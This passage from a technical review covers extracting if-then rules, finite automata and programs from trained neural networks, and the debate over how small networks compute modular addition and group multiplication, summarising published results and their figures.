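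Extraction was less successful on a harder version. Each case had ten numbers between 0 and 1, and the answer was the XOR of the first two after rounding. The networks were 95–96% accurate, the best extracted rules 94%, and a decision tree learned directly from the data 84.4%. When the answer depended on three of the ten numbers, the direct tree's accuracy fell to 52.3%, little better than guessing, while the best network scored 92.3% and the best rules 83.4%. Standard tree-learning programs do poorly here because no single number is informative. Training a network first therefore helped to find the structure of the domain, even though extraction lost some of it.

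The extracted rules also fell short of a formula for this domain. Four if-then rules would describe the two-number version perfectly, but Trieu and Son's rule set grows in proportion to the size of the network, and they concede that it may be hard to inspect. The rule set still helped identify which hidden units mattered. On the three-number task, they cut the hidden units from 128 to 10 with almost no loss, leaving the network at 92.1% and the rules at 82.8%.

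Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik (2021) developed ECLAIRE, which produces rules that map inputs directly to a class without mentioning hidden units. They reported an accuracy of 91.8% ± 2.6 points on the two-number task. In Trieu and Son's comparison, ECLAIRE did better than the older methods DeepRED and REM-D, but worse than their own system.

*Layerwise symbolic knowledge extraction from deep neural networks* (Odense, 2019) describes an inherent problem with extracting rules layer by layer. Errors in the rules for one layer pass into the rules for the next and compound. If the rules for each of four layers were right 95% of the time, and their errors were independent, the whole chain would be right only about 81% of the time.

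Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2020), in *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*, avoided this by examining each layer separately and taking its inputs from the real network. They searched for M-of-N rules that minimise E + βC, where E is the rule's error in predicting a unit's output and C is the rule's complexity. A larger β favours simpler rules.

A rule's complexity here is the number of conditions it contains when written out in full, put on a logarithmic scale from 0 to 1. "At least 2 of A, B, C" becomes three pairs, or six conditions. For one unit in a network trained on pictures of clothing, the most accurate rule was "at least 5 of 13", which has 6,435 conditions when written out. With a small penalty for complexity, the best rule was "at least 3 of 4", which has 12 conditions and about 1.7 times the error. With a heavy penalty, it was a single condition with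 about five times the error.

They found that the last layer was much easier to describe than the others. In a network that recognises handwritten digits, rules for the last layer agreed with it 99.6% of the time at a complexity of 0.7, and 98.7% of the time at 0.06. For the hidden layers, they often couldn't find rules that were both simple and accurate. This difficulty depends partly on the network's design. When they replaced ReLU with tanh, the lowest error for each layer stayed about the same, but much simpler rules came close to it. A more thorough search might also find better rules, since theirs did not try every possible one.

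Even the good rules for the last layer have conditions about the activity of hidden units, so they do not describe the domain. Someone would still have to work out what those units respond to in the picture.

### Faithful rules and short rules

Some methods are designed to match the network exactly, however long the result. Seidel and Borghoff (2025), in *Deriving equivalent symbol-based decision models from feedforward neural networks*, trace the activity that each input produces, layer by layer, and merge the resulting paths into one decision tree. *NN2Rules* (2022) converts a network into a list of rules that has the same accuracy by design. The list can be very long, and Golea proved that finding the shortest one is NP-hard.

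*NN2Rules* also tests shortening the list by deleting every rule that no training example satisfies. On three of four datasets, this changed accuracy by less than one percentage point, and on one of those three accuracy rose. On the fourth, a car evaluation dataset, accuracy fell from 96.2% to 94.2%. Some of the new cases satisfied rules that had been deleted.

Shortening a set of rules can also make it more accurate. In *From MLPs to Logic*, presented in July 2026, Alsowail, Ho and Mackie approximated a network for diagnosing breast tumours with a decision tree that contained 14 rules. The network was 94% accurate, the full set of rules 89%, and a selection of four rules 92%. For diabetes, the network was 77% accurate, the full set of 31 rules 72%, and a selection of eight 73%. They define fidelity but give no figures for it, so their results don't show whether the smaller sets are closer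 to the network than the full sets or further from it.

The same conflict appears when images are altered to fool a network. Odense and d'Avila Garcez replaced the last layer of their digit network with rules and tested it on 1,000 images with tiny changes designed to fool the original. The original got every one wrong, while the version with rules got 376 right, which it could only do by giving different answers from the original. Zhou's advice to choose between predicting well and describing the network therefore applies to deep networks too.

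Comparisons are harder because researchers define fidelity differently. Trieu and Son define it as the rules' accuracy divided by the network's. In one of their designs, the rules were 94% accurate and the network 95.2%, a ratio of nearly 99%. But the rules are wrong on 6% of cases and the network on 4.8%, so if these are all different cases, the two agree only 89.2% of the time. Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano reviewed 273 studies on symbolic explanations of deep networks, 79 of which extracted symbolic descriptions from networks after training. Their July 2026 review, *Symbols and Neurons*, finds that evaluation methods vary widely and recommends that researchers report faithfulness alongside accuracy.

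Fidelity on test cases also doesn't show whether a rule matches the network on other inputs. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) treats an extracted rule as a claim about every possible input, so a single exception would refute it. The paper classifies types of rule by how much computation it takes to check whether they hold for every input.

### Whether separate networks give the same rules

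Under the consistency criterion of Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, rules from separate training runs should classify cases alike. In principle, this is simple to measure by training several networks with different seeds, extracting rules from each, and counting how often two sets of rules classify a case the same way.

Studies have often trained enough networks to do this but reported other results. Towell and Shavlik trained 110 networks for each task, by repeating ten-fold cross-validation eleven times, and published average error rates. Alexander and Mozer averaged their results over ten sets of starting weights. They also printed the rule they extracted most often for the voting data, but not how often they extracted it.

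Published fidelity figures put a lower limit on how often the rules from two networks agree. Suppose the networks agree on every case and each set of rules has a fidelity of 94.1%, like TREPAN's trees for heart disease. Each set then departs from the networks' shared answers on 5.9% of cases, so the two sets agree on at least 88.2%. At the 85.7% fidelity of the promoter trees, the minimum falls to 71.4%. Any disagreement between the networks would lower these limits.

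Trieu and Son trained networks on different parts, or folds, of the XOR data. With one network design, ECLAIRE's rules were 99.5% accurate on one fold and about 65% on another. The networks averaged 95.2% over the five folds, so the worst must have scored at least 76%, and on the weaker fold the rules lost at least 11 points of their network's accuracy. If the two sets of rules kept their accuracies on a common set of cases, they could agree on at most about 65.5% of them. Trieu and Son's own rules were more stable, and across the folds they used the two features that determine the answer most often. But changing the fold changes both the training data and the network, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the seed from the effect of the data.

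Sets of rules that classify alike can look quite different, even when they come from a single network. Alsowail and colleagues used three methods to choose the most important of the 14 rules for breast tumours. One removed rules and measured the change in accuracy, another scored rules by the features they used, and the third used Shapley values, a technique from game theory that averages what each rule adds to different combinations of the others. The methods selected eleven, five and four rules, with accuracies of 92%, 90% and 92% respectively. Only two rules appeared in all three selections. For diabetes, the best selection from the removal tests left out rule 12, which was the most influential rule for predicting the disease by Shapley value.

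*SIRUS* (2019) was designed to be stable in this stricter sense. It extracts rules from random forests, large collections of decision trees built with some randomness. On one dataset, two older methods, RuleFit and Node harvest, produced long lists of rules that differed between runs on the same data. SIRUS produced the same six rules each time and predicted as well as they did. Forcing Node harvest down to six rules made it much less accurate, so brevity alone does not explain the result. The guarantee for SIRUS covers repeated runs on the same data, but an equivalent for neural networks would also have to handle networks that learned slightly different functions from those data.

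## State machines and programs extracted from trained networks

If-then rules suit inputs of a fixed size, such as a patient's record, but they work badly for sequences. One example is parity, which is whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. Changing any one bit changes the answer, so every rule has to mention every bit, and covering strings of 20 bits takes 524,288 rules. M-of-N rules would shorten the list, but it still wouldn't apply to strings of 21 bits. A short program can handle strings of any length by starting with s = 0 and switching s between 0 and 1 each time it reads a 1.

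A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and updates a list of numbers, its hidden state, after each symbol using the same weights. If only a limited number of hidden states matter, the network behaves like a finite automaton. This is a machine with a fixed set of states, a table that gives the next state for each state and symbol, and a yes-or-no answer for each state. The automaton for parity has two states, even and odd.

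### Dividing up the hidden states

Hidden states rarely repeat exactly, so anyone extracting an automaton has to decide which ones to treat as the same state. In 1996 Omlin and Giles divided the range of each hidden unit into equal intervals, which splits the space of hidden states into boxes. They ran the network from its starting state and recorded which box each symbol led to. Other researchers grouped the hidden states with k-means, an algorithm that sorts points into a preset number of clusters.

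Both methods fix how the hidden units' values are divided before extraction begins. Suppose a parity network has one hidden unit, whose value is about 0.2 after an even number of 1s and 0.9 after an odd number. Cutting the range from 0 to 1 in half gives the correct automaton. Another training run might produce values of 0.6 and 0.9. The same cut would put both in one box, so the automaton would give every string the same answer. Finer cuts avoid this but create more boxes. Even two intervals per unit give 256 boxes for a network with 8 hidden units, the size Omlin and Giles used, and about 10¹⁵ for one with 50.

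### Using the network as a teacher

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, developed the division during extraction. They used L*, Angluin's 1987 algorithm, which builds an automaton by querying a "teacher", here the trained network, about whether a given string is acceptable and whether a proposed automaton is correct. If the proposed automaton is wrong, the teacher must supply a counterexample, a string that the automaton misclassifies.

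For a network that has learned to recognise balanced brackets, the process goes like this:

1. L* tries short strings. The network accepts the empty string and "()", and rejects "(", ")" and "((". An automaton with two states, accept and reject, fits these answers.
2. That automaton also accepts "))", because "(" and ")" both lead to its reject state and a further ")" leads back out. The network rejects "))", so L* splits the reject state. One of the new states means that a single bracket is open, and the other means that nothing can balance the string any more.
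3. The three-state automaton puts "((" in the hopeless state and so rejects "(())". The network accepts "(())", and L* adds a state for two open brackets.
4. The next counterexample, "((()))", adds a state for three open brackets, and so on.

Weiss and colleagues' method found these same counterexamples, in this order, for one of their networks.

Finding counterexamples is the hard part, because nobody can test a network on every string. Weiss and colleagues build a second, cruder automaton by dividing the network's hidden-state space into regions, starting with a single region. When the two automata disagree about a string, the method runs the network on it. The string is a counterexample if the L* automaton is wrong, and if the crude automaton is wrong, the method splits one of its regions in two. Every state in the final L* automaton reflects a real difference in the network's behaviour.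 However, the two automata can agree and both be wrong about the network, so the method doesn't guarantee that the final automaton matches it.

In one test, Weiss and colleagues generated 54 random automata, trained a network on the language of each, and allowed 30 seconds per extraction. Their method recovered exactly the language the network was meant to learn in 36 cases. Omlin and Giles's method, using two intervals per unit, could not complete an automaton for networks like these in 1,000 seconds. Its partial results often had more than 60,000 states, for languages that need only ten states.

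For balanced brackets, the training strings had up to 11 levels of nesting. After 400 seconds, the extracted automaton handled eight levels and agreed with the network on 99.98% of the training strings. When the researchers looked for counterexamples by random sampling instead, the automaton extracted from the same network handled only two levels and agreed on 87.12%. Their method also found an unbalanced string that the network accepted, although the network had classified all of its roughly 44,600 training strings correctly.

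The method worked less well on a network trained to recognise simple email addresses. The network scored 100% on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings, but the method quickly found that it accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. The method produced no small automaton, and after about three minutes L* proposed one with 134 states, whose accuracy on the training strings was close to chance. Weiss and colleagues suspect that the network had learned something too complicated for any small automaton. The network's computation seems to have no short formula, even though the domain does.

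A correct automaton for brackets nested up to d levels needs d + 2 states, so no finite automaton covers every depth. A program can use a counter instead of adding a state for each level.

### Python code from recurrent networks

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI Black Box*, turned recurrent networks into Python programs with an automatic method, MIPS. It has four steps:

1. Search for the smallest network that performs the task perfectly.
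2. Simplify its weights without changing what it computes.
3. Match its hidden states to whole numbers or bits, which turns the network into a set of lookup tables.
4. Find short formulae that reproduce the tables, and put them in a Python loop.

The second step deals with a weight symmetry. Any invertible linear transformation of a network's hidden state leaves its outputs unchanged, as long as the other weights change to match. For example, suppose a network outputs the sum of the last two inputs. It could store the current input a and the previous input b, and output a + b. When a new input x arrives, it moves a into b and puts x in a. It could also store p = a + b and q = a − b, and output p. The update is then less obvious, with p becoming x + (p + q)/2 and q becoming x − (p + q)/2.

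When the update is linear, MIPS converts its weights to Jordan normal form, a standard arrangement in which almost every entry is zero. All the equivalent versions have the same Jordan form, apart from the order of its blocks. In the example, this conversion turns p and q back into a pair of numbers, one of which is copied into the other. Further steps remove leftover scales and offsets, and round any weight within 0.01 of a whole number.

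Michaud and colleagues print the code for a network that adds the last five inputs, with and without this treatment. In the untreated code, the variables start at values such as 198 and 483, and a typical line is b − c − d − e + x + 480. In the treated code, each of five variables passes its value to the next, and the output is their sum.

In the third step, MIPS looks for regular spacing among the hidden values. For instance, 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 are 0.2 plus 1.5 times 1, 2, 4 and 5, so they can represent those whole numbers. In a network that adds binary numbers, the hidden states fell into four clusters, enough to represent two bits. MIPS tried all 24 ways of labelling the clusters and kept the one that gave the shortest program.

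That program used the standard method of adding by hand with carrying. Each output bit is the XOR of the carry and the two input bits, and the new carry is 1 if at least two of those three bits are 1. Michaud and colleagues used a verification tool to prove that the program correctly adds any binary numbers. The proof is a much stronger guarantee than accuracy on test cases, but it is possible only because the correct answer has a precise definition.

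MIPS produced perfectly accurate programs for 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, a language model that newer ones have long overtaken, solved 30 from examples, and 13 of MIPS's successes were not among them. The results depended heavily on the kind of formula needed:

| Formula needed | Tasks | Solved by MIPS |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, in whole numbers | 18 | 17 |
| Logical, in bits | 15 | 10 |
| Nonlinear, in whole numbers | 27 | 5 |
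| Outside the method's scope | 2 | 0 |

MIPS solved parity but not balanced brackets. Michaud and colleagues kept only the 62 tasks that a network had learned perfectly, so the failures came from extraction. In some cases, noise put a few wrong entries in the lookup tables, and the automatic search could not find the formula even though a person could still see it. In others, such as finding the most frequent number, the network stored information in continuous values that do not reduce to a finite set of states.

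### Networks designed to become code

Another approach is to design the network so that its weights translate directly into a program. *A neural network model of perception and reasoning* (2020) introduced essence neural networks for this kind of purpose, with units meant to be interpretable from the start. Lin explains in *Distilling generalizable rules from data using Essence Neural Networks* that these networks learn without the gradual weight adjustments of ordinary training.

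*Deep Distilling* (Blazek, Venkatesh and Lin, 2021) converts these networks into code with loops, nested conditions and intermediate variables. The code is equivalent to the network by design and is usually orders of magnitude shorter. When the data came from known rules, the method recovered them exactly.

These cases included cellular automata, which are grids of cells that all update by the same rule. The simplest kind is a row of black and white cells. Each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours, so a table with eight entries describes the rule. Code that applies such a table in a loop works on a row of any length. Blazek and colleagues report that the extracted code solved problems in arithmetic, computer vision and optimisation that were orders of magnitude larger than those in the training data. For problems with no known exact or practical solution,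 the rules resembled human-designed algorithms and performed as well or better.

Deep distilling is good evidence that learning from examples can lead to an exact, general program. It is weaker evidence about ordinary networks, because the method can't be applied to an already trained network.

### Programs from ordinary transformers

Transformers process all positions in a sequence together, so a step-by-step automaton does not describe them naturally. In 2021 Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav proposed RASP, a programming language whose operations resemble a transformer's parts. "Select" determines which positions each position draws on, "aggregate" combines the values found there, and elementwise operations work on each position separately.

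Much of the early work used specially built networks. Tracr, a 2023 compiler, turns RASP programs into transformer weights. *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (2024) trains a model to reverse the process, one of several models that read weights and write code. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) describes how Friedman and colleagues trained transformers that can be converted into readable programs. They did this by restricting the weights during training to those that correspond to valid programs, according to *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026).

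Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, removed this restriction. They trained small transformers of one to four layers in the standard way, then extracted programs in two steps. The first step translates the whole network into a version of RASP. The translation is exact if a fixed scaling can replace layer normalisation, an operation that rescales a network's activity according to its spread. But the resulting program can be very large, because every path through the network gets its own variable. The second step deletes lines and substitutes simpler operations as long as the program still matches the network on at least 90% of inputs. To match on an input, the program must give the same output as the network at every position scored in training.

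A one-layer network trained to find the most frequent symbol in a string gave a program of 56 lines, and a four-layer network gave one of 16,201,616 lines. Both shrank to equivalent three-line programs. These calculate each symbol's share of the string and use it as the symbol's score, so the most common symbol scores highest.

The program for brackets nested up to four levels also counts. At each position it calculates the proportions of opening brackets, closing brackets and start markers so far. There is always one start marker, so the program can use its proportion to check whether fewer than four brackets are open. If so, it allows another opening bracket. It allows a closing bracket if there are more opening than closing brackets, and the end of the string if the numbers are equal. An automaton for the same language needs six states. Both are correct formulae for the domain, but raising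 the limit to 12 levels would add eight states to the automaton and change only one number in the program.

Huang and colleagues trained transformers on strings of up to 50 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 150. They found networks that still worked on the longer strings for eight of eleven algorithmic tasks, and they extracted programs for all eight. On parity, one of the other three tasks, the best transformer was right on 93.9% of short strings but only 63.2% of those longer than 100 symbols, so it had not learned the general rule that MIPS recovered from a recurrent network. They also tested 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by precise rules. Networks handled longer strings in 14 of them, and extraction succeeded for nine.

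Huang and colleagues interpret failed extractions from networks that cannot handle longer strings as a sign that these networks contain no short program. This is plausible, but a failed extraction doesn't prove it. For brackets, the method worked at depths of two, four and 12 but failed at three, even though that network also handled longer strings perfectly. That network and four others depended on ordinary layer normalisation, which the method cannot translate.

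Many of the programs are also harder to read than the bracket example. Only 34% of the select operations matched one in the researchers' library of simple operations. Most of the rest contain tables of learned numbers that a person has to interpret.

### Whether different seeds give the same program

Every language that a finite automaton can recognise has exactly one smallest automaton, apart from the names of its states, and L* always proposes the smallest automaton that fits the answers it has received. So if two networks accept the same strings and extraction succeeds on both, it yields the same automaton, whatever their weights. But Weiss and colleagues did not test whether networks trained from different seeds accept the same strings. Michaud and colleagues trained each network design they tried with five seeds, but they needed only one to succeed and published one program per task.

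Huang and colleagues tested this directly. For each of the eight algorithmic tasks, they trained ten transformers that differed only in their seeds. They then counted the distinct programs, along with the distinct circuits, meaning the connections that remained after they had pruned each network:

| Task | Networks with an extracted program | Distinct circuits | Distinct programs |
|---|---|---|---|
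| Most frequent symbol | 10 | 7 | 1 |
| Majority of 0s and 1s | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| Sorting | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| Copying backwards, no repeated symbols | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| Copying, no repeated symbols | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Copying, no repeated pairs | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| Three interleaved majorities | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Counting up | 1 | 1 | 1 |

On the first two tasks, all ten networks gave the same program even though their circuits differed. A program does not record which layer or attention head carries out an operation, so it leaves out some of the chance differences between networks. The programs for copying varied more. Some programs contain tables of learned numbers, which can vary between networks with the same circuit. The average correlation between these tables was 1.00 for majority and 0.96 for sorting, but 0.67 for copying backwards.

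Some of the variety may come from the extraction method. Huang and colleagues repeated the pruning on 21 networks with different penalties for length. Ten networks gave the same program in every sufficiently faithful run, and the other 11 gave more than one. But some differences in procedure look real. Among networks that copied strings without repeated pairs, one combined each symbol with its neighbours in an elementwise operation, while another used only select and aggregate. Both almost perfectly copied strings about three times as long as any in their training data.

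## The same task learned many times: modular addition and group multiplication

Huang and colleagues compared ten networks per task, which is enough to show that the seed can matter but too few to show how far trained networks can differ. Other researchers have trained hundreds of networks on modular addition. Each network receives two whole numbers, a and b, and must give the remainder when a + b is divided by n. For example, if n is 12, as on a clock, 10 + 3 gives 1.

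The true rule is known before training starts, so researchers can easily tell whether a formula taken from a network is right about the domain. They can check all n² possible input pairs, which is only 3,481 when n = 59. The networks are also small enough to analyze unit by unit. Even so, researchers have disagreed since 2023 about what these networks learn.

### A formula made of cosines

The network receives a and b as arbitrary labels, with nothing to indicate that 3 comes after 2. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how small transformers add such labels modulo n. Training places the n numbers around a circle, with a at the angle 2πfa/n. The whole number f, called the frequency, is the number of times counting from 0 to n goes round the circle. For n = 5 and f = 1, consecutive numbers are 72° apart. For f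 = 2 they are 144° apart, so the order around the circle becomes 0, 3, 1, 4, 2.

Adding two numbers then amounts to adding two angles. The network holds each point as a cosine and a sine, and a standard identity gives the cosine of the combined angle: cos(x + y) = cos x·cos y − sin x·sin y. A similar step compares the result with every possible answer c. The network does this for several frequencies and adds up the results:

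score of c = Σ cos(2πf(a + b − c)/n), summed over the network's frequencies f

The answer with the highest score wins. When c is correct, a + b − c is either 0 or n, so every cosine equals 1, its maximum. For n = 5, the scores depend on how far c is from the correct answer, counting around the clock face:

| Distance from the correct answer | f = 1 | f = 2 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
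| 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
| 2 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |

With either frequency alone, the correct answer leads by 0.69. With both, it leads by 2.5, because the wrong answers that score close to the correct one at one frequency score low at the other. Combining frequencies matters more for larger n. For n = 113, the correct answer leads by only 0.0015 with a single frequency.

Networks trained from different seeds can use different frequencies and still implement this formula. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) lists the frequencies for four seeds with n = 113. One network used 16, 30 and 56; another used 43, 49, 52 and 53; a third, 19, 25, 33 and 56; and the last, 11, 12 and 18. Only 56 appears in more than one network. Like the factors 2 and 3 in the two-weight network, the frequencies describe how one network gets the answer rather than anything about addition.

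However, some sets of frequencies do not work. If n = 6 and f = 2, the scores for c and c + 3 are always equal, so a network with only that frequency could not distinguish 1 from 4. When n is prime, any single frequency is enough in principle.

Nanda and colleagues confirmed their account by analysing the network's weights and activity and by removing particular frequencies. They were studying grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later starts to answer new questions correctly. They divided training into three phases, in which the network memorises answers, then builds up the cosine mechanism, then loses the memorised answers. A network can therefore answer every training example correctly long before its answers to new questions follow any short formula.

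### Clock and pizza

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) found that a small change in design led to a different procedure. The researchers trained transformers with n = 59 and compared two in detail. One had ordinary attention, which can multiply quantities that depend on a and b, and it followed the procedure above, which they named the clock. The other gave every position the same fixed amount of attention, which made multiplying the cosines harder, and it averaged the two points instead.

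On a 12-hour clock face, the average of the points for 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2. The average of 8 and 8 is at 8, directly opposite. Both pairs add up to 4, and both averages lie on one line through the centre. Every possible sum has its own line, so the network only needs to find which line the average is on. The lines divide the circle into slices, hence the name pizza. This takes absolute values, which a pair of ReLU units can supply, and leads to a slightly different formula for each frequency:

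score of c = |cos(πf(a − b)/n)| · cos(2πf(a + b − c)/n)

The extra factor measures how far the average is from the centre, so it falls to zero for numbers on opposite sides of the clock face. For example, 1 and 7 average to the centre, and so do 2 and 8, although their sums are different. Using several frequencies makes up for this, since numbers that are opposite at one frequency are usually closer together at another. For n = 5 and f = 1, the lead of the correct answer drops from 0.69 when a = b to 0.21 when a and b are two apart. With both frequencies, it never falls below 1.12.

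To test the distinction, Zhong and colleagues measured how much the correct answer's score varies for reasons other than the difference a − b. On a scale from 0 to 1, the pizza network scored 0.17 and the clock network 0.85. They also compared the effects of small changes to the two inputs, which should be alike in a pizza and generally different in a clock. The similarity was 99% in the pizza network and 33% in the clock network. When they reduced the pizza network to a single circle, the pizza formula explained more than 99% of the variation in its scores, and the clock formula about 75%.

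That reduced network answered only 32.8% of questions correctly, and it failed at particular values of a − b, as the formula predicts. With three circles it reached 91.4%, compared with 100% for the clock network with three.

As the researchers gradually increased the strength of attention, the networks switched fairly sharply from pizza to clock, and wider networks switched only at higher strengths. Some networks appeared to combine the two designs, and many others fitted neither neatly. Among transformers that reached perfect accuracy, only 34% of those with one layer arranged the numbers in clean circles, compared with between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers.

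If they work properly, both procedures pick the same answer to every question. The dispute is about the scores behind the answers and the steps that produce those scores.

### Representations of groups

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set of operations that can be combined and undone. Another is S₅, the 120 ways of rearranging five objects, where the result depends on the order in which the rearrangements are combined. Chughtai and colleagues proposed that networks learn one general algorithm for all finite groups, using what mathematicians call representations.

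A representation assigns a square table of numbers, or matrix, to each operation, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined operation. For modular addition, the matrix for a is a rotation by 2πfa/n. The trace of a matrix is the sum of the entries on its diagonal, and for a rotation by the angle θ it is 2cos θ. The cosine formula is therefore a special case of a more general one, in which each representation ρ takes the place of a frequency:

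score of c = Σ trace of ρ(a·b·c⁻¹), with a weight for each ρ

Here c⁻¹ is the operation that undoes c. If c is the correct answer, a·b·c⁻¹ leaves everything where it was, so the trace is as large as it can be.

For S₅, the most important term comes from the standard representation, where the trace of a rearrangement is the number of objects it leaves in place, minus 1. The score of c is therefore the number of objects that c and the true answer send to the same position, minus 1. The correct answer agrees on all five objects and scores 4. Two different rearrangements of five objects can agree on three at most, so no other answer scores above 2.

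Chughtai and colleagues examined one S₅ network closely and found that two representations accounted for 84.8% of the variation in its scores. One was the standard representation, and the other records only whether a rearrangement takes an even or odd number of swaps. Removing the remaining variation reduced the network's test loss by 70%. The tables that convert inputs into internal activity varied in only 17 of a possible 120 independent directions, exactly the number these two representations need.

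They then trained networks with other seeds, designs and groups. The networks still used the general formula, but they varied in which representations they used and the order in which they learned them. The researchers called this weak universality, meaning that the networks' solutions belong to one family, but which of them a given network learns is arbitrary. Under strong universality, every network would have learned the same solution, so studying one would have been enough.

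### Cosets instead of matrices

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the S₅ set-up and reached a different conclusion. They trained 128 one-hidden-layer networks on S₅ and another 100 on S₆, the group of rearrangements of six objects.

Their explanation relies on cosets, equal-sized blocks into which a smaller group divides a larger one. One such block contains every rearrangement that moves object 1 to position 5. To test whether the combined result belongs to it, a hidden unit can work like this:

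1. Give the five positions the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4.
2. Find where the first rearrangement sends object 1, and take minus the value of that position.
3. Find which position the second rearrangement moves to position 5, and add its value.

The total is zero exactly when the two positions match, meaning that the combined rearrangement takes object 1 to position 5. A ReLU unit outputs only positive totals, so it misses half of the mismatches, and a second unit with the signs reversed detects the other half. The 25 tests of this type, one for each pairing of object and position, together identify all 120 rearrangements.

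In over 99.2% of hidden units, the values varied less, usually far less, within the cosets of a subgroup than overall. Removing the units that did not fit this pattern left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 S₅ networks. Accuracy in the other two fell to 99% and 98%.

The researchers also altered the networks to test whether the totals have to cancel. Reversing the sign of one input reduced accuracy to 0%, while reversing both left it at 100%. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value, which lets a single unit detect every mismatch, made the networks' errors even smaller. Apart from the even-or-odd representation, they found no sign that the networks stored matrices or multiplied them.

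They also proposed that the scores match the traces because the network counts how many cosets c shares with the true answer. For the standard representation, counting shared cosets is equivalent to computing the trace, since two rearrangements share one of the 25 cosets for each object they send to the same position. The two groups of researchers therefore agree on a formula for the scores but disagree about how the network calculates it.

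### Turning explanations into guarantees

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, argued that each side had found half of the structure. A unit's values depend on one representation and are also constant on cosets, because the network uses a small set of vectors that the representation only permutes. The standard representation of S₅ has five of these vectors, one for each object, and a complete circuit has a unit for every ordered pair of them, 25 in all.

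This also explains why, in Chughtai and colleagues' results, the standard representation appeared far more often than another of the same size. The other representation needs at least ten vectors, and so 100 units.

Wu and colleagues then used an unusually strict test, reasoning that someone who understands a network should be able to prove how accurate it is without trying every input. Their program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly and calculates the margin by which it scores each correct answer above the alternatives. The program then finds an upper limit on how far the real network's scores differ from the ideal ones. Wherever the margin is greater than this limit, the real network must be right.

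They applied the test to 100 networks trained on S₅. Their own explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of them, in about a third of the time it took to try all 14,400 inputs. It guaranteed nothing for roughly half of the networks, and the coset explanation guaranteed nothing for any of the 100.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a failed guarantee is only weak evidence against an explanation, because the program may make overly cautious assumptions. But they found concrete faults in many of the networks for which the guarantee failed. In some, a vector that should have been the same throughout the circuit varied from unit to unit, and in others some of the pairs were missing. They also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that could not have been using the coset method, and the results went in the same direction, so those interventions are less decisive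 than they first appeared. About half of the 100 networks still had no complete explanation, even though all of them had learned the same task with the same design.

### One template for every network

In 2025 McCracken and colleagues tried to settle the matter for modular addition by describing the networks more abstractly, in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*. They start from a "simple neuron", a hidden unit whose input is the sum of two cosines:

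cos(2πf(a − s)/n) + cos(2πf(b − t)/n)

The shifts s and t differ from unit to unit. A unit's outgoing weight for the answer c is proportional to cos(2πf(c − s − t)/n). For example, if s = 2 and t = 3, the unit is most active when a = 2 and b = 3, and it adds most to the score for the answer 5. Together, many units with the same frequency but different shifts approximate one term of the cosine formula.

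Reordering the numbers shows how units with different frequencies are related. For n = 5 and f = 2, counting in steps of 3 gives the order 0, 3, 1, 4, 2. In that order the unit's values rise and fall once, just as those of a unit with f = 1 do in the ordinary order. A set of adjacent numbers in this new order is an **approximate coset**. For example, a unit with f = 2 centred on 0 is positive for the approximate coset 2, 0 and 3.

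Exact cosets arise when the frequency and n have a common factor. With n = 66 and f = 11, a unit gives the same value to all numbers with the same remainder after division by 6. With n = 67, which is prime, no two numbers are exactly equivalent in this way, but some are nearly equivalent.

The proposed algorithm resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, a classical result about recovering a number from its remainders. Suppose a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. The first condition allows 3, 10, 17 and so on, the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on, and only 10 is on both lists. In the networks, each frequency narrows the answer to an approximate coset, and adding the scores finds the number that scores high at every frequency. For n = 5, frequency 1 gives positive scores to the correct answer and its two neighbours, and frequency 2 gives them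 to the correct answer and the other two numbers, so only the correct answer has a positive score at both.

How many frequencies does this take? McCracken and colleagues treat the frequencies as random and calculate how many are enough to put the correct answer clearly ahead. If a network has m frequencies, they want every wrong answer to trail by more than δm, with probability at least ρ. Their condition is:

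m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

With ρ = ½ and δ ≈ 0.156, this reduces to m > ln n, so the number of frequencies grows only logarithmically (O(log n)), from five for n = 113 to nine for n = 4,999. The exact numbers are best treated as estimates, because the derivation uses approximations that are poor for some values and assumes that all frequencies contribute equally. It also shows only that this many frequencies are enough. All four seeds that Chughtai and colleagues list for n = 113 needed four or fewer.

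The experiments cover both transformers and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are plain networks without attention:

- **Number of frequencies.** They trained MLPs for values of n from 3 to 4,999 and transformers for values up to 4,013. A logarithmic curve fitted the number of frequencies very closely in both.
- **Shape of the units.** They replaced the units of networks with one to four layers by fitted cosines and checked whether accuracy stayed at 100%. They trained ten seeds for each combination of learning rate and weight penalty, and a combination passed only if all ten did. A large part of the range passed. Sums of simple cosines were enough in every layer of the MLPs, but the later layers of transformers also needed terms in cos(2πf(a + b)/n).
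- **Preference for exact cosets.** Among 5,000 networks trained with n = 66, frequencies that share a factor with 66 were more common than others.

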